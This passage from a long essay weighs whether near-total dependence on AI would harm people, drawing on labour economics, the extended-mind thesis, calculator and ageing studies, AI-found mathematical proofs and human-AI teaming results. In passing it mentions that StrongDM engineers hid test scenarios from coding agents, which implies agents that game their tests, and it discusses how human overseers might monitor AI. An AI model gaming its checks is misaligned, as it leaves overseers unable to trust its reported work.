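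They tested this on 303 occupations by comparing job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise by how rare and specialised the words in each task description were. This is crude, since a task with an obscure name may be easy, but it helped to predict pay. Wages tended to rise and employment to fall in occupations whose remaining and newly added tasks required more expertise. In a later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) put the wage gain at 18% for a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise a job requires.

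The essay applies the same reasoning to AI. Senior software engineers should benefit when AI takes over routine code, because they can focus on design and difficult problems. Junior engineers' pay should fall, because routine code is the part of their job that requires expertise. Whether they would still learn enough to become senior engineers is a separate question. But this division of labour already looks dated at a company like StrongDM, where agents have taken over much of the design too.

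The accounting clerks benefited because computers did not automate their hardest work. Programmers could automate a task only if someone could spell out its rules, and experts often can't. As the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote, "we know more than we can tell". Modern AI learns from examples instead, and Autor and Thompson say it has arguably overcome this obstacle. The clerks' experience is therefore weak evidence of how engineers will fare with AGI.

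Autor and Thompson find more hope in new kinds of work. About 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialities that did not exist in 1940, and few people in 1940 could have predicted them. Future specialities may be just as hard to imagine, but they would help only if people mastered them before AI did. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still be working in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's. They are less certain about 2040 and 2050, and they take seriously the possibility that human labour will lose all its scarcity value.

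### Work that people want a person to do

After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. For a while, such teams could beat computers playing alone. Then the programs improved so much that it became unclear whether the person added anything. Yet human chess is thriving, because spectators care who makes the moves. Susskind argues that Kasparov was wrong both to see a future in centaur chess and to doubt that ordinary chess had one.

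Susskind gives several reasons why people might prefer a human even when a machine is better. They may find a painting more beautiful because a person made it, or enjoy watching someone push the limits of human ability. At the end of their lives, they may want to be with someone who both understands and feels their suffering. Others hold that a person should do certain things, such as sentencing a criminal, no matter how well a machine could do them.

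In some markets, buyers still choose human work, such as hand-tailored suits and handmade furniture, although factories make cheaper versions. Susskind relies on examples like these but gives no figures for how much extra buyers pay. But in other markets, many people have replaced their accountants with tax software and their financial advisers with automated ones. Narayanan and Kapoor note in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that copywriters and translators have already suffered substantial job losses, which suggests that many people who buy product descriptions or translated manuals don't much mind who wrote them.

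The preference for human work might also weaken as AI improves. A reader who would pay $20 for a human novel rather than $2 for an equally good AI novel might change her mind if the AI novel were far better. Susskind suggests that people could come to prefer AI's art because it drew on more experience than any single person could have. Buyers also have to be able to tell which work is human. If novelists could secretly use AI and sell the result as their own, readers would have less reason to pay extra.

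Moral objections to automation could last longer. If someone thinks that only a person may sentence another person, no improvement in AI judges will change her mind. But if she prefers human judges because they explain their decisions better, she may change her mind when AI judges give better explanations.

Demand for work done by people protects creative work more than technical work. Hardly anyone would pay more to cross a bridge because a person had done the calculations. Even in the arts, this demand might support only a few people, just as a handful of chess champions can entertain a worldwide audience.

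### An economy that would not miss people

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) accepts that people could still work and earn wages after AGI, but argues that they would become marginal to the economy. He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and assumes that computing power will grow without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must keep expanding for the economy to grow, from supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows. Bottleneck work includes producing energy and advancing science, while his tentative examples of supplementary work include literature and design.

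In his model, AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it too. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. Suppose people do all the reviewing and AI does all the designing. When computing power doubles, AI produces twice as many designs, but people can't review any more than before. It then makes sense to use some of the new computing power for reviewing, and as computing power keeps growing, AI ends up doing almost all of both.

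Human reviews are then worth only the computing power they save:

hourly wage = price of computing power × computing power needed to do an hour of the person's work

The reviewer's $0.40 comes from this rule. People whose supplementary work AI has not taken over earn even less than this formula allows, because otherwise automating that work would be profitable.

Wages would stay above zero, but their share of total income would shrink towards zero. Restrepo illustrates this with rough estimates of computing power. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, all the world's computers can currently perform about 10²¹, and they might eventually reach 10⁵⁴. By these figures, eight billion brains together have at least 80,000 times the computing power of today's computers. If computers reached the upper limit, brains would provide a negligible fraction of all computing power,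 and nearly all income would go to the owners of computers.

Restrepo argues that people's total wages would be at least as high as before AI, since they could always set up a zone without AGI and work as they used to. The reviewer earns only $0.40 an hour, but AI designs cost $0.10 each, so she can buy four with an hour's pay. Working alone, she could have made one in that time. But she also needs somewhere to live, and she may have to compete for land and energy with companies that run data centres. Restrepo replies that people own the land too, and that wages and land income together would still rise, though a renter who owns no land would not receive the land income.

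Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but work today is already partly automated, and moving from here to full automation could lower wages even if they ended up higher than with no automation. The owners of AI might also use their wealth to gain political power and pay workers less than Restrepo predicts.

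They also question whether AI could replace everyone even in principle. Sports fans want to see human struggle, so it is hard to say what an AI equivalent of an athlete would be. Restrepo answers this sort of objection by arguing that enough computing power can compensate for the missing human touch. He asks whether parents would refuse to let a superhuman AI doctor treat their sick child because it lacked that touch. Parents probably would not, but the example applies less well to sport, where the human struggle is part of what fans want.

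The future Restrepo describes may also be far away. Thompson and colleagues show that yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52% in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, although specialised chips kept improving for longer. They also cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision can already do, hiring people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But delay would not necessarily protect wages. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) describes one case in which people's share of tasks declines only slowly in the long run, but long-run wages in the model still stagnate.

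Today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working. After AGI, "we would not be missed."

### How slowly AI might spread

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more practical case for partnership in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work. Only the last transforms an economy, and they expect it to take decades. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they trained and organised workers.

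AI may face similar delays. A survey in August 2024 found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but this accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Caution also slows adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which is little help when the doctor hasn't yet noticed the disease.

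As AI spreads, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it. People would audit systems, monitor them for unusual behaviour and build in automatic shut-offs. They do not want people to approve every action, because people would either approve actions without checking them or make the firm uncompetitive. Firms would still be tempted to let AI work without human oversight, but Narayanan and Kapoor think badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business.

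The main example given is self-driving cars, where Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, outlasted more reckless rivals such as Cruise. This is decent evidence that the market can reward caution, but it is odd evidence for a continuing human role, since Waymo's cars replace human drivers.

Narayanan and Kapoor think few real-world tasks are like chess, where a person teamed with a computer can hardly do better than defer to it. They predicted, for example, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They reasoned that chance plays a large part in both, and that people already do about as well as it allows. Their confidence in human oversight relies on this prediction, because an overseer would be of little use if the AI could forecast events much better than she could or could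 easily persuade her.

Slow adoption would not by itself mean that people stay necessary. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. Electricity did transform factories, though it took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to know what would come after the world they describe. A slow transition would give schools and governments more time to act, but a profession can still lose its skills over that time.

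### Useful without being skilled

Even if all four arguments are correct, people could still become near-totally dependent on AI, because a person can have a role without being an expert. The inventory clerks, for example, kept working alongside computers and almost tripled in number, but their jobs came to require less skill.

Comparative advantage might leave people doing physical work rather than reviewing what AI produces. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that moving and handling objects, which people find easy, can require far more computing power than mathematics. People could therefore keep doing physical bottleneck tasks for a very long time, and wages could remain a meaningful share of income. In such an economy, AI might design all the bridges while people poured the concrete, so everyone could have a job without anyone being able to check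 a design.

Even if people remained reviewers, they might review badly. Nobody would spend six years and $350,000 on an engineering degree to earn $0.40 an hour. Reviewers could earn much more if work couldn't proceed without their approval, but that might be true only because the law required a human signature, and the person signing would not need to understand the engineering drawings. Firms will pay for a reviewer's expertise only as long as she catches mistakes that another AI would miss.

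People often need no technical skill to decide what they want. The people of a town can choose between a footbridge and a road bridge without knowing how to build either. They need an engineer to tell them whether the design will carry the crowd on market day, and AI might take over that part.

Demand for human-made work does the most to preserve skill, because people are often paying for the skill itself. A concert violinist, for example, would still have to practise. But this demand is strongest in the arts, sport and crafts, so a society could still have skilled violinists after losing everyone able to repair the software that runs its power grid.

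## The case that deep dependence would do little harm

Almost nobody today could repair a power grid, make insulin or grow enough food to live on, and most people rarely think about it. Some writers believe that dependence on AI could be about as deep and do about as little harm, even in a society that could not repair the software behind its own power grid. They accept that people will lose skills, but doubt that anyone will miss most of them.

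### Depending on strangers

No one person knows how to make a pencil, which takes foresters, miners, chemists and lacquerers. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah uses this well-known example to argue that human ability resides in networks of people as well as in individuals. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because botanists and gardeners knew the difference. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using results he trusted without rederiving them. If relying on botanists and other mathematicians does no harm, perhaps people could rely on AI just as safely.

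However, Putnam could use the word "elm" without being able to tell an elm from a beech because botanists could tell them apart. If botanists also relied on AI to do this, nobody would notice when it started calling beeches elms.

There are also many botanists, and they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose a patient asks three surgeons whether she needs an operation, and each surgeon is wrong one time in twenty. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only once in 8,000 cases. Three copies of one AI with the same error rate would usually be wrong together, so the second and third opinions would add almost nothing. Real surgeons share some errors because they read the same textbooks, and AI systems from different companies would not share all of theirs. But a patient can also ask surgeons where they trained and why they disagree. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou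 (2026), in *Position*, warn of "oracle-style centralization of knowledge". They point out that when AI finds, filters, combines and presents sources in one place, people have fewer chances to notice where a claim came from.

AI suppliers could also fail together. A doctors' strike doesn't stop engineers from working, but a cyberattack on one AI company might stop both professions at once. Defenders of dependence have a partial answer. Appiah notes that a language model is, in one sense, a fixed set of numbers that someone could download to a laptop. A country could keep copies of several models in its own data centres, where no foreign company could switch them off. These copies would protect the country against a bankruptcy or a trade dispute, but not against a flaw that all the models shared or a war that destroyed the data centres.

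### Skills that have lost their purpose

The University of Chicago announced in June 2026 that it would give all its students and staff access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Critics feared that students would never learn to write or argue. Cordasco disagrees in *No, AI won't deskill students*, arguing that if AI does a task badly, people still need the skill, and students who rely on the AI will get poor marks until they learn it. If AI does the task well, Cordasco argues, people no longer need the skill, and losing it matters no more than forgetting how to work out a square root on paper.

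He admits that the case is less clear when a student needs a skill but finds this out too late. He blames universities for this, because they have always let some fluent, empty essays pass. AI has only made such essays much easier to produce.

The first half of the dilemma works only if someone can recognise bad work. Today's professors can, because they learned to write without AI. Their successors may not have, and Cordasco's students would then get good marks for bad essays. He answers that judging work is a separate skill from producing it, as a mediocre footballer can be a fine coach. Students could learn to judge by assessing the AI's work and having someone correct their mistakes. That seems plausible, but whoever corrects them must already be a good judge, so each generation would have to train the next.

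The second half assumes that people know the AI is good, but test results can mislead them, as they did with the sepsis tool. A skill may also have uses besides the obvious one. A reader of Cordasco's essay commented that a machine that lifts heavy weights doesn't remove the benefit of lifting them yourself, and that writing essays may train the mind in the same way.

Appiah thinks the relevant comparison is between people who use AI and people who don't. One study pooled data from 24,000 colonoscopy patients and found that AI assistance raised overall detection rates by roughly 20%. Patients would benefit from that even if their doctors became slightly worse at working alone. But they benefit only while the AI is working, and the size of the benefit is less certain than this study suggests, since Margondai and colleagues cite a randomised trial of the same kind of AI that found no improvement.

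### A notebook as part of a mind

A more radical defence is that a person who uses a tool well enough has not lost the skill at all. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe people playing Tetris, a computer game about fitting falling shapes into gaps. Players often press a button to turn a shape on the screen and see whether it will fit. Choosing and pressing the button takes about 0.3 seconds, while turning the shape in the imagination takes about a second. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head also counts as thinking when it happens outside.

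Clark and Chalmers extend this to beliefs with a story about Inga and Otto, who both want to visit a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook where he writes everything important. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory, and that the notebook is part of his mind.

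If that is right, measuring unassisted performance might be a mistake. Asking how well an engineer designs bridges without her AI would be like asking how well she designs them without part of her brain. She might lose the AI, but Clark and Chalmers argue that people also lose the use of their brains when asleep or drunk. They think a tool only has to be reliably available when its user needs it.

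Otto's notebook has four features that make it a good candidate for part of his mind:

- He rarely acts without consulting it when it has relevant information.
- He can get at the information easily.
- He automatically accepts what he finds there.
- He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. In 1998 they thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for people who were unusually dependent on computers and trusting of them.

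Margondai and colleagues focus on the automatic acceptance. Otto does not check his notebook against other sources, but AI models often sound confident when they are wrong, so their users should check. An engineer who checks the AI's designs is consulting it, and she still needs the skill to check. If she accepts them automatically, the AI more plausibly counts as part of her mind, but its errors end up in the bridges she designs. This objection would weaken if AI became so reliable that checking almost never found a mistake. Even then, the engineer may never have considered the reasoning behind a design the AI has just produced, whereas Otto decided what to write in his notebook.

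Depending on an AI could be dangerous even if it were part of its user's mind. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who has mistakenly written "51st Street" in his notebook and therefore walks to the wrong place. Anyone who secretly changed Otto's notebook could send him there too. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. On this view, a company that updated an AI used by a million engineers would be altering a million minds, and switching it off would be more like causing a brain injury than taking away a tool.

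### Plato's warning about writing

For at least 2,400 years, people have worried about tools that do mental work. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus, promising that it will improve people's memories. Thamus answers that people will stop practising their memories and become forgetful, and that they will read a great deal and seem wise without being so.

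Thamus was partly right that writing would weaken memory. Appiah recalls the bards who memorized whole epics, which hardly anyone can do now. But writing also made law, reliable history and science possible, and Thamus's warning survives because Plato wrote it down. Appiah sees the same pattern in later tools such as the calculator and the modern car engine, where individuals lost a skill but overall performance rose.

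*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, groups large AI models with writing, print and internet search because they let people use information that others have accumulated. If that is right, someone who depends on AI partly depends on other people, as a reader in a library does.

The political philosopher Eric Schliesser (2026), in *On The Governance of LLMs, and The University (of Chicago)*, draws a different lesson from the story. King Thamus tells Theuth that inventors are poor judges of the harm their inventions do, and Schliesser thinks the king had reason to worry about officials as well as students. Writing made bureaucracy possible, and with it rulers who think they understand places they know only from reports. This weakness stays hidden until something goes badly wrong, such as the failure of a bridge that nobody repaired, and by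 then it is often too late for a small fix. Writing was still worth having, but it created a problem that governments have to manage to this day.

A few false alarms are weak evidence that the next one will be false. Writing could store an argument, but a person still had to think of it. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be different because it takes over the composing, though they call this a hypothesis with only early and limited support. Gutoreva and colleagues also accept that earlier tools changed how people think without making them think worse. They worry that AI now explains, weighs evidence and recommends what to do, because people learn to judge by doing that work themselves.

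### What the calculator studies measured

Researchers have tested the worry about calculators directly. Hembree and Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies, and Ellington (2003) combined 54. Margondai and colleagues summarise both reviews as showing that calculators improved students' calculation and problem-solving. Ellington found improvement when students could also use calculators in the test, but mixed results, though no harm, when they could not. Hembree and Dessart's positive findings had one exception, as sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students in fourth grade, at about age nine.

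The main message of the Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* is that calculators help as long as pupils also learn mental methods. According to Schools Week, the foundation's review recommended frequent, unrestricted access for secondary pupils but advised against daily use in primary schools.

These findings are good evidence that students can still learn a skill that a machine also has if their teachers insist, but we can learn little from them about a society that has stopped teaching the skill. A calculator also leaves more of the problem to the student than an AI model does. To work out how many 40-seat buses 130 children need, a student with a calculator has to realise that she should divide, and that 3.25 buses means four. An AI model can answer the whole question. A closer comparison would be a class that gave every word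 problem to AI and then took a test without it.

### Technology and older minds

The largest body of evidence that dependence would do little harm concerns ageing. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, combined 57 studies of 411,430 adults, with an average age of 69 when the studies began. They compared the "digital dementia" hypothesis, that a lifetime of using technology weakens people's minds, with the "technological reserve" hypothesis, that it helps to preserve them.

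People who used computers, smartphones or the internet had 58% lower odds of cognitive impairment. If 20 in every 100 non-users were impaired, for example, about 10 in every 100 users would be. In studies that followed people for six years on average, users' risk of cognitive decline was 26% lower. The links remained after the analysis accounted for education, wealth and health.

But all the studies were observational, so they cannot show that technology protected anyone. People whose memory is starting to fail may give up their computers because they find them confusing, which would produce the same pattern. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. A later summary, *Does Use of Digital Technologies Help or Harm Cognition among Older Adults?* (Benge and Scullin, 2026), reports that 22 studies adjusted for health and 15 for socio-economic status. Even so, if ordinary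 technology severely damaged older minds, we would expect some sign of it in a sample this large, and none of the 57 studies found a higher risk of dementia.

The results apply only loosely to generative AI. The articles came out between 2011 and 2024, so most of the data must predate widespread use of chatbots. The participants took up computers as adults, after finishing school and learning their trades, so the results don't show what happens to someone who grows up with AI. Dementia is also a much broader loss than deskilling. An accountant could forget how to prepare a tax return without software and still pass every memory test.

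### Life without necessary work

Even if AI never failed, people might feel empty if nobody needed their skills. An essay in Prospect discusses whether anyone should want to live in a world where full automation had arrived without any harm or disruption.

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of work because most jobs, as modern economies organise them, are bad for workers. He worries more that automation in the rest of life could make people passive and weaken the link between what they do and what happens. His favoured solution is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits with invented stakes. They could still become highly skilled, as chess players do by spending years mastering a game whose results nobody needs.

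In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Even hobbies would lose some of their point, since nobody would need to exercise to stay fit or study to learn. Bostrom thinks people could still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities they enjoy for their own sake. They could also have purposes that only they can fulfil, such as keeping a promise to a friend to climb a mountain without help.

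Appiah's examples of a bakery and pulp mills give a little evidence of how people feel when machines take over their skill. At a Boston bakery in the 1970s, Greek men judged the bread by sight and smell, burned their arms on the ovens and were proud of their craft. By the 1990s, a more varied group of men and women baked by touching icons on a screen. The bread was still good and more people could do the job, but it paid less and the workers knew they were not really bakers. At pulp mills that switched to computers, one operator felt as if he were riding a powerful horse while someone behind him held the reins. Another was pleased that thinking had become part of his job. These workers all still had to work for a living, so they may be a poor guide to how people would feel in Danaher's or Bostrom's world.

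Appiah worries most that people could lose judgment, imagination and empathy, which he thinks make them human. Games might preserve some of these abilities, but it is hard for people to practise making serious decisions if none of their decisions has serious consequences.

Danaher and Bostrom give a good answer to the claim that a life without necessary work must be worthless. But the good life they describe depends on AGI continuing to do that work, and their argument does not make a failure, such as a city's water pumps stopping, any less harmful.

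### What remains of the view

Most of what Appiah and Cordasco say about individual skills still holds despite these objections. People lost little when they forgot Morse code or began washing their clothes in machines, and losing many of the skills that AI replaces will probably do as little harm. It would be a waste for everyone to keep all of these skills just in case.

But both writers also want some people to keep the skills that matter in an emergency. Cordasco would train a few surgeons to operate when their equipment fails and a few pilots to fly when the automation stops. Appiah mentions that the US Naval Academy brought back training in basic navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy could jam satellite signals. If a society kept such skills alive in all its essential professions, it would not be near-totally dependent on AI. Their arguments therefore support deep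 dependence for most people, provided that some can still do essential work without AI.

A society without the reserve would need to be very confident that its AI would keep working. A disastrous failure with a one in 1,000 chance each year would have almost a 10% chance of happening within a century.

Cordasco would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to preserve a skill. That seems right for long division but wrong for running a water supply, because training engineers a city never needs is a much smaller loss than having none when it needs them.

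## Does AI still need people to do creative and technical work?

Whether mathematicians, programmers and designers are still needed, except as a backup in case AI fails, is a factual question, and the answer has been changing by the month. By late 2026, AI had done some very hard work from start to finish, while people did little more than pick the problem. In other work, people still did a great deal. The cases can be compared by who chose the problem, who did the work and who checked it.

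### Two proofs on one day

The determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, it is ad − bc. The permanent is the same sum with every minus sign changed to a plus, so for this table it is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows and columns, both sums have more than two quintillion terms. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination computes the determinant in a few thousand steps, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent.

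In 1979, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no fast way to compute the permanent. Complexity theorists, who study how hard problems are to compute, write his conjecture as VP ≠ VNP. VP is roughly the class of formulas that a computer can evaluate with additions and multiplications in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. VNP contains all of VP and includes the permanent. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that many experts saw the conjecture as a step towards P versus NP, the most famous open question in computer science.

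On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture, and OpenAI released another a few hours later. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least this many steps, for some positive constant c and large enough n:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

Any fixed power n^k equals 2^(k × log n), with the logarithm to base 2. Since (log n)^(4/3) is log n times (log n)^(1/3), and (log n)^(1/3) grows without limit, the bound eventually exceeds n^k however large k is. OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but gives the same conclusion. In *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the field's most important result of the year so far.

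AI did almost all the work on Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Valiant had posed 47 years earlier. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and translated the argument into about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Anthropic's researchers helped to improve the presentation. Lean checked the proof, but no mathematician had done so when the company released it.

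The lack of a human reader matters less than it once would have. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Lean certifies a proof to a higher standard than journals normally demand. A central conjecture could therefore be proved before anyone outside the company had followed the argument.

Even with machine checking, people have one job that is hard to hand over, which is making sure that a formal statement means what they intended. Lean can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement. The company Succinct faced this problem when it used Claude to produce a machine-checked version of a cryptography paper. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* puts the total human time at one to two times what it took to write the paper, compared with the usual ten times. Most of that time went on statements and definitions, which people reviewed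 over dozens of rounds.

How much this job matters depends on the work. Valiant's conjecture takes a few lines to state, while a full cryptographic protocol can require someone to audit a thousand lines of Lean. A commercial product could be harder still, because a tool could provably meet its specification and still break the payroll system if the specification didn't cover payroll.

### From helper to source of the ideas

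On the same day as the two proofs, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the shortest total length, such as the least cable that will join all the houses in a town. The new method takes time proportional to the size of the network, while the best earlier method that made no random choices took very slightly longer. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson mentions that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it.

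Khanna and his co-authors wrote that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the argument, simplified it and made it clearer. People and AI still shared the work, but most people would have expected the opposite roles, with the person having the idea and the machine filling in the details.

Other papers from the same month describe a more equal partnership. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), which addresses a related problem, says its authors developed the ideas behind its two theorems in discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra, then verified everything themselves. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which concerns the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, says AI helped with some of the proofs and with the writing. These statements are only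 a rough guide to who did what. People often can't say afterwards which side of a long conversation an idea came from, and career concerns can influence what researchers report.

Still, AI is improving quickly. Willison (2025) quoted Aaronson as saying in September 2025 that AI could help an expert get unstuck but almost certainly could not write a whole research paper, at least not a good one. Aaronson suggested that this might be called "a sweet spot", but in his own field it lasted little more than a year. Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he dreamed of an AI that could take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proof. He thought this was a long way off, and it did not occur to him that AI would soon find the proofs itself.

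AI still fails at most of the hardest problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Fortnow believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own, although he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

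People had not solved the other 90% of the problems either, so AI's failure to solve them does not show that people are still needed. People have a role there only if they can solve those problems on their own or by working with AI.

### Forty-three million lines of proof

People had a larger part in Axiom Math's work on the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways to rotate a cube so that it looks the same as before. All finite groups are built from finite simple groups, much as matter is built from chemical elements, and the classification is a complete list of the finite simple groups. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list was complete, in more than 500 articles totaling about 15,000 pages.

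Axiom had AI agents rewrite this proof in Lean. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, and the project produced about 43.1 million lines of code. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day, without days off, would need about four years to read it all. People had chosen the theorem and found the original proof, the agents translated it, and Lean checked the translation.

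The agents could not simply copy the articles, because the translation exposed 34 noteworthy points that needed repair, as well as many typographical errors and mistakes in tables. The most serious problem concerned a result called the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the team had to take a different route. Axiom consulted several of the group theorists whose work the classification rests on about the list of errors. People had relied for decades on a proof with gaps they hadn't noticed, and the agents found those gaps in under a month, which weakens the assumption that human review is the safe option.

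People mostly organised the work. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, most of whom worked on the engineering and eight on the mathematics. The team gave the AI agents an initial blueprint that broke the enormous proof into parts.

Organisation also mattered in a similar project. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof that mathematicians had expected to take years, and proved 30,300 smaller theorems on the way. Early attempts had failed because the agents duplicated one another's work and lost track of which results depended on which. *Prove2Me* (2026), from Columbia University's DAPLab, describes the platform that solved these problems by splitting the theorem into small tasks and recording how they fitted together.

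The agents in these projects needed human managers, which is good evidence that people were useful in 2026. Someone who believes in a lasting partnership could cite this, but it is weak evidence that people will still be useful in 2030. Once a platform is built, every later project can use it, and AI might learn to divide large tasks into smaller ones, since that is itself a cognitive task.

### Software and research

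Lean makes mathematics unusually easy to automate, because it can reject a bad proof at once so that the AI can try again. Most software has no equivalent check, since a program can pass every test and still be so badly organised that nobody would want to maintain it.

How far a software firm can do without people therefore depends heavily on how often AI makes mistakes. Margondai and colleagues discuss an analysis in which Toby Ord found that AI agents' results on tasks of different lengths fit a simple model, where an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each minute of a task. Under that model, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing an eight-hour task would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven minutes. On anything longer, somebody or something has to catch the mistakes. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that the length of task AI could finish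 with a 50% chance of success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length of task an agent could do with 99% reliability would grow from seven minutes to eight hours in about three and a half years.

If a machine can reliably catch mistakes, an AI that often fails can keep trying until it succeeds. When each attempt has an even chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times. Lean makes this possible for proofs. To get software that a maintainer would want to keep, a firm needs either a very good automatic checker or a person to judge the code. StrongDM's engineers were trying to build such a checker when they hid their test scenarios from the coding agents.

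The length of a task matters in research too. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, based on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. The best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those agents are long out of date, and AI has since solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades, so the experts' lead may well be gone. Still, the comparison shows how people could seem unnecessary on a short project but essential on a long one that uses the same AI.

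### Work for a client

Most creative and technical work is ordinary paid work, such as drawing a floor plan, designing a sales brochure or writing a legal memo. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark consists of 1,320 such tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, and professionals graded the results without knowing which came from AI. Margondai and colleagues report that the graders rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the human expert's in just under half of the tasks.

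That figure is too old to show what AI can do now, especially since the 2025 models did about three times as well as the 2024 models. How the test divided the work is more informative, with people choosing every task, writing the instructions and judging the results. Margondai and colleagues criticise a popular claim that AI does such tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper, because it leaves out this human work. If an AI makes a brochure in two minutes, but its user spends an hour explaining what she wants and another hour correcting the result, she has saved much less time than the two minutes suggest.

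Checking creative work also differs from checking engineering work. No software can verify a film score the way Lean verifies a mathematical proof, so a director listens to the music and decides whether it suits the scene. If she likes it, it has no hidden fault that could make it fail later, as an engineering design might. She needs to know her film, but doesn't need to know how to compose. AI could therefore take over composing completely and still need a person to approve each score, and her approval would do nothing to preserve the skill of composing.

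Employers don't necessarily hand work over to AI just because it can do it. Margondai and colleagues cite a study by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces. It found that two years after chatbots began to spread, they had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations. This fits the view that AI spreads slowly through an economy. But the study looked at chatbots that answer questions, and agents that do a whole job give employers much more reason to reorganise.

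### Does a person improve a stronger AI?

People might stay useful even where AI is better than they are, if the two together did better than the AI alone. Researchers had tested this many times before the current models existed. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone, and the two together on the same task.

Margondai and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, an effect size equal to the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The last column of the table gives each effect size as a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

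| What the team was compared with | Effect size (g) | Share of the other side's scores that an average team would beat |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 74% |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | 41% |
| The person, where the person was better | +0.46 | 68% |
| The AI, where the AI was better | −0.54 | 29% |

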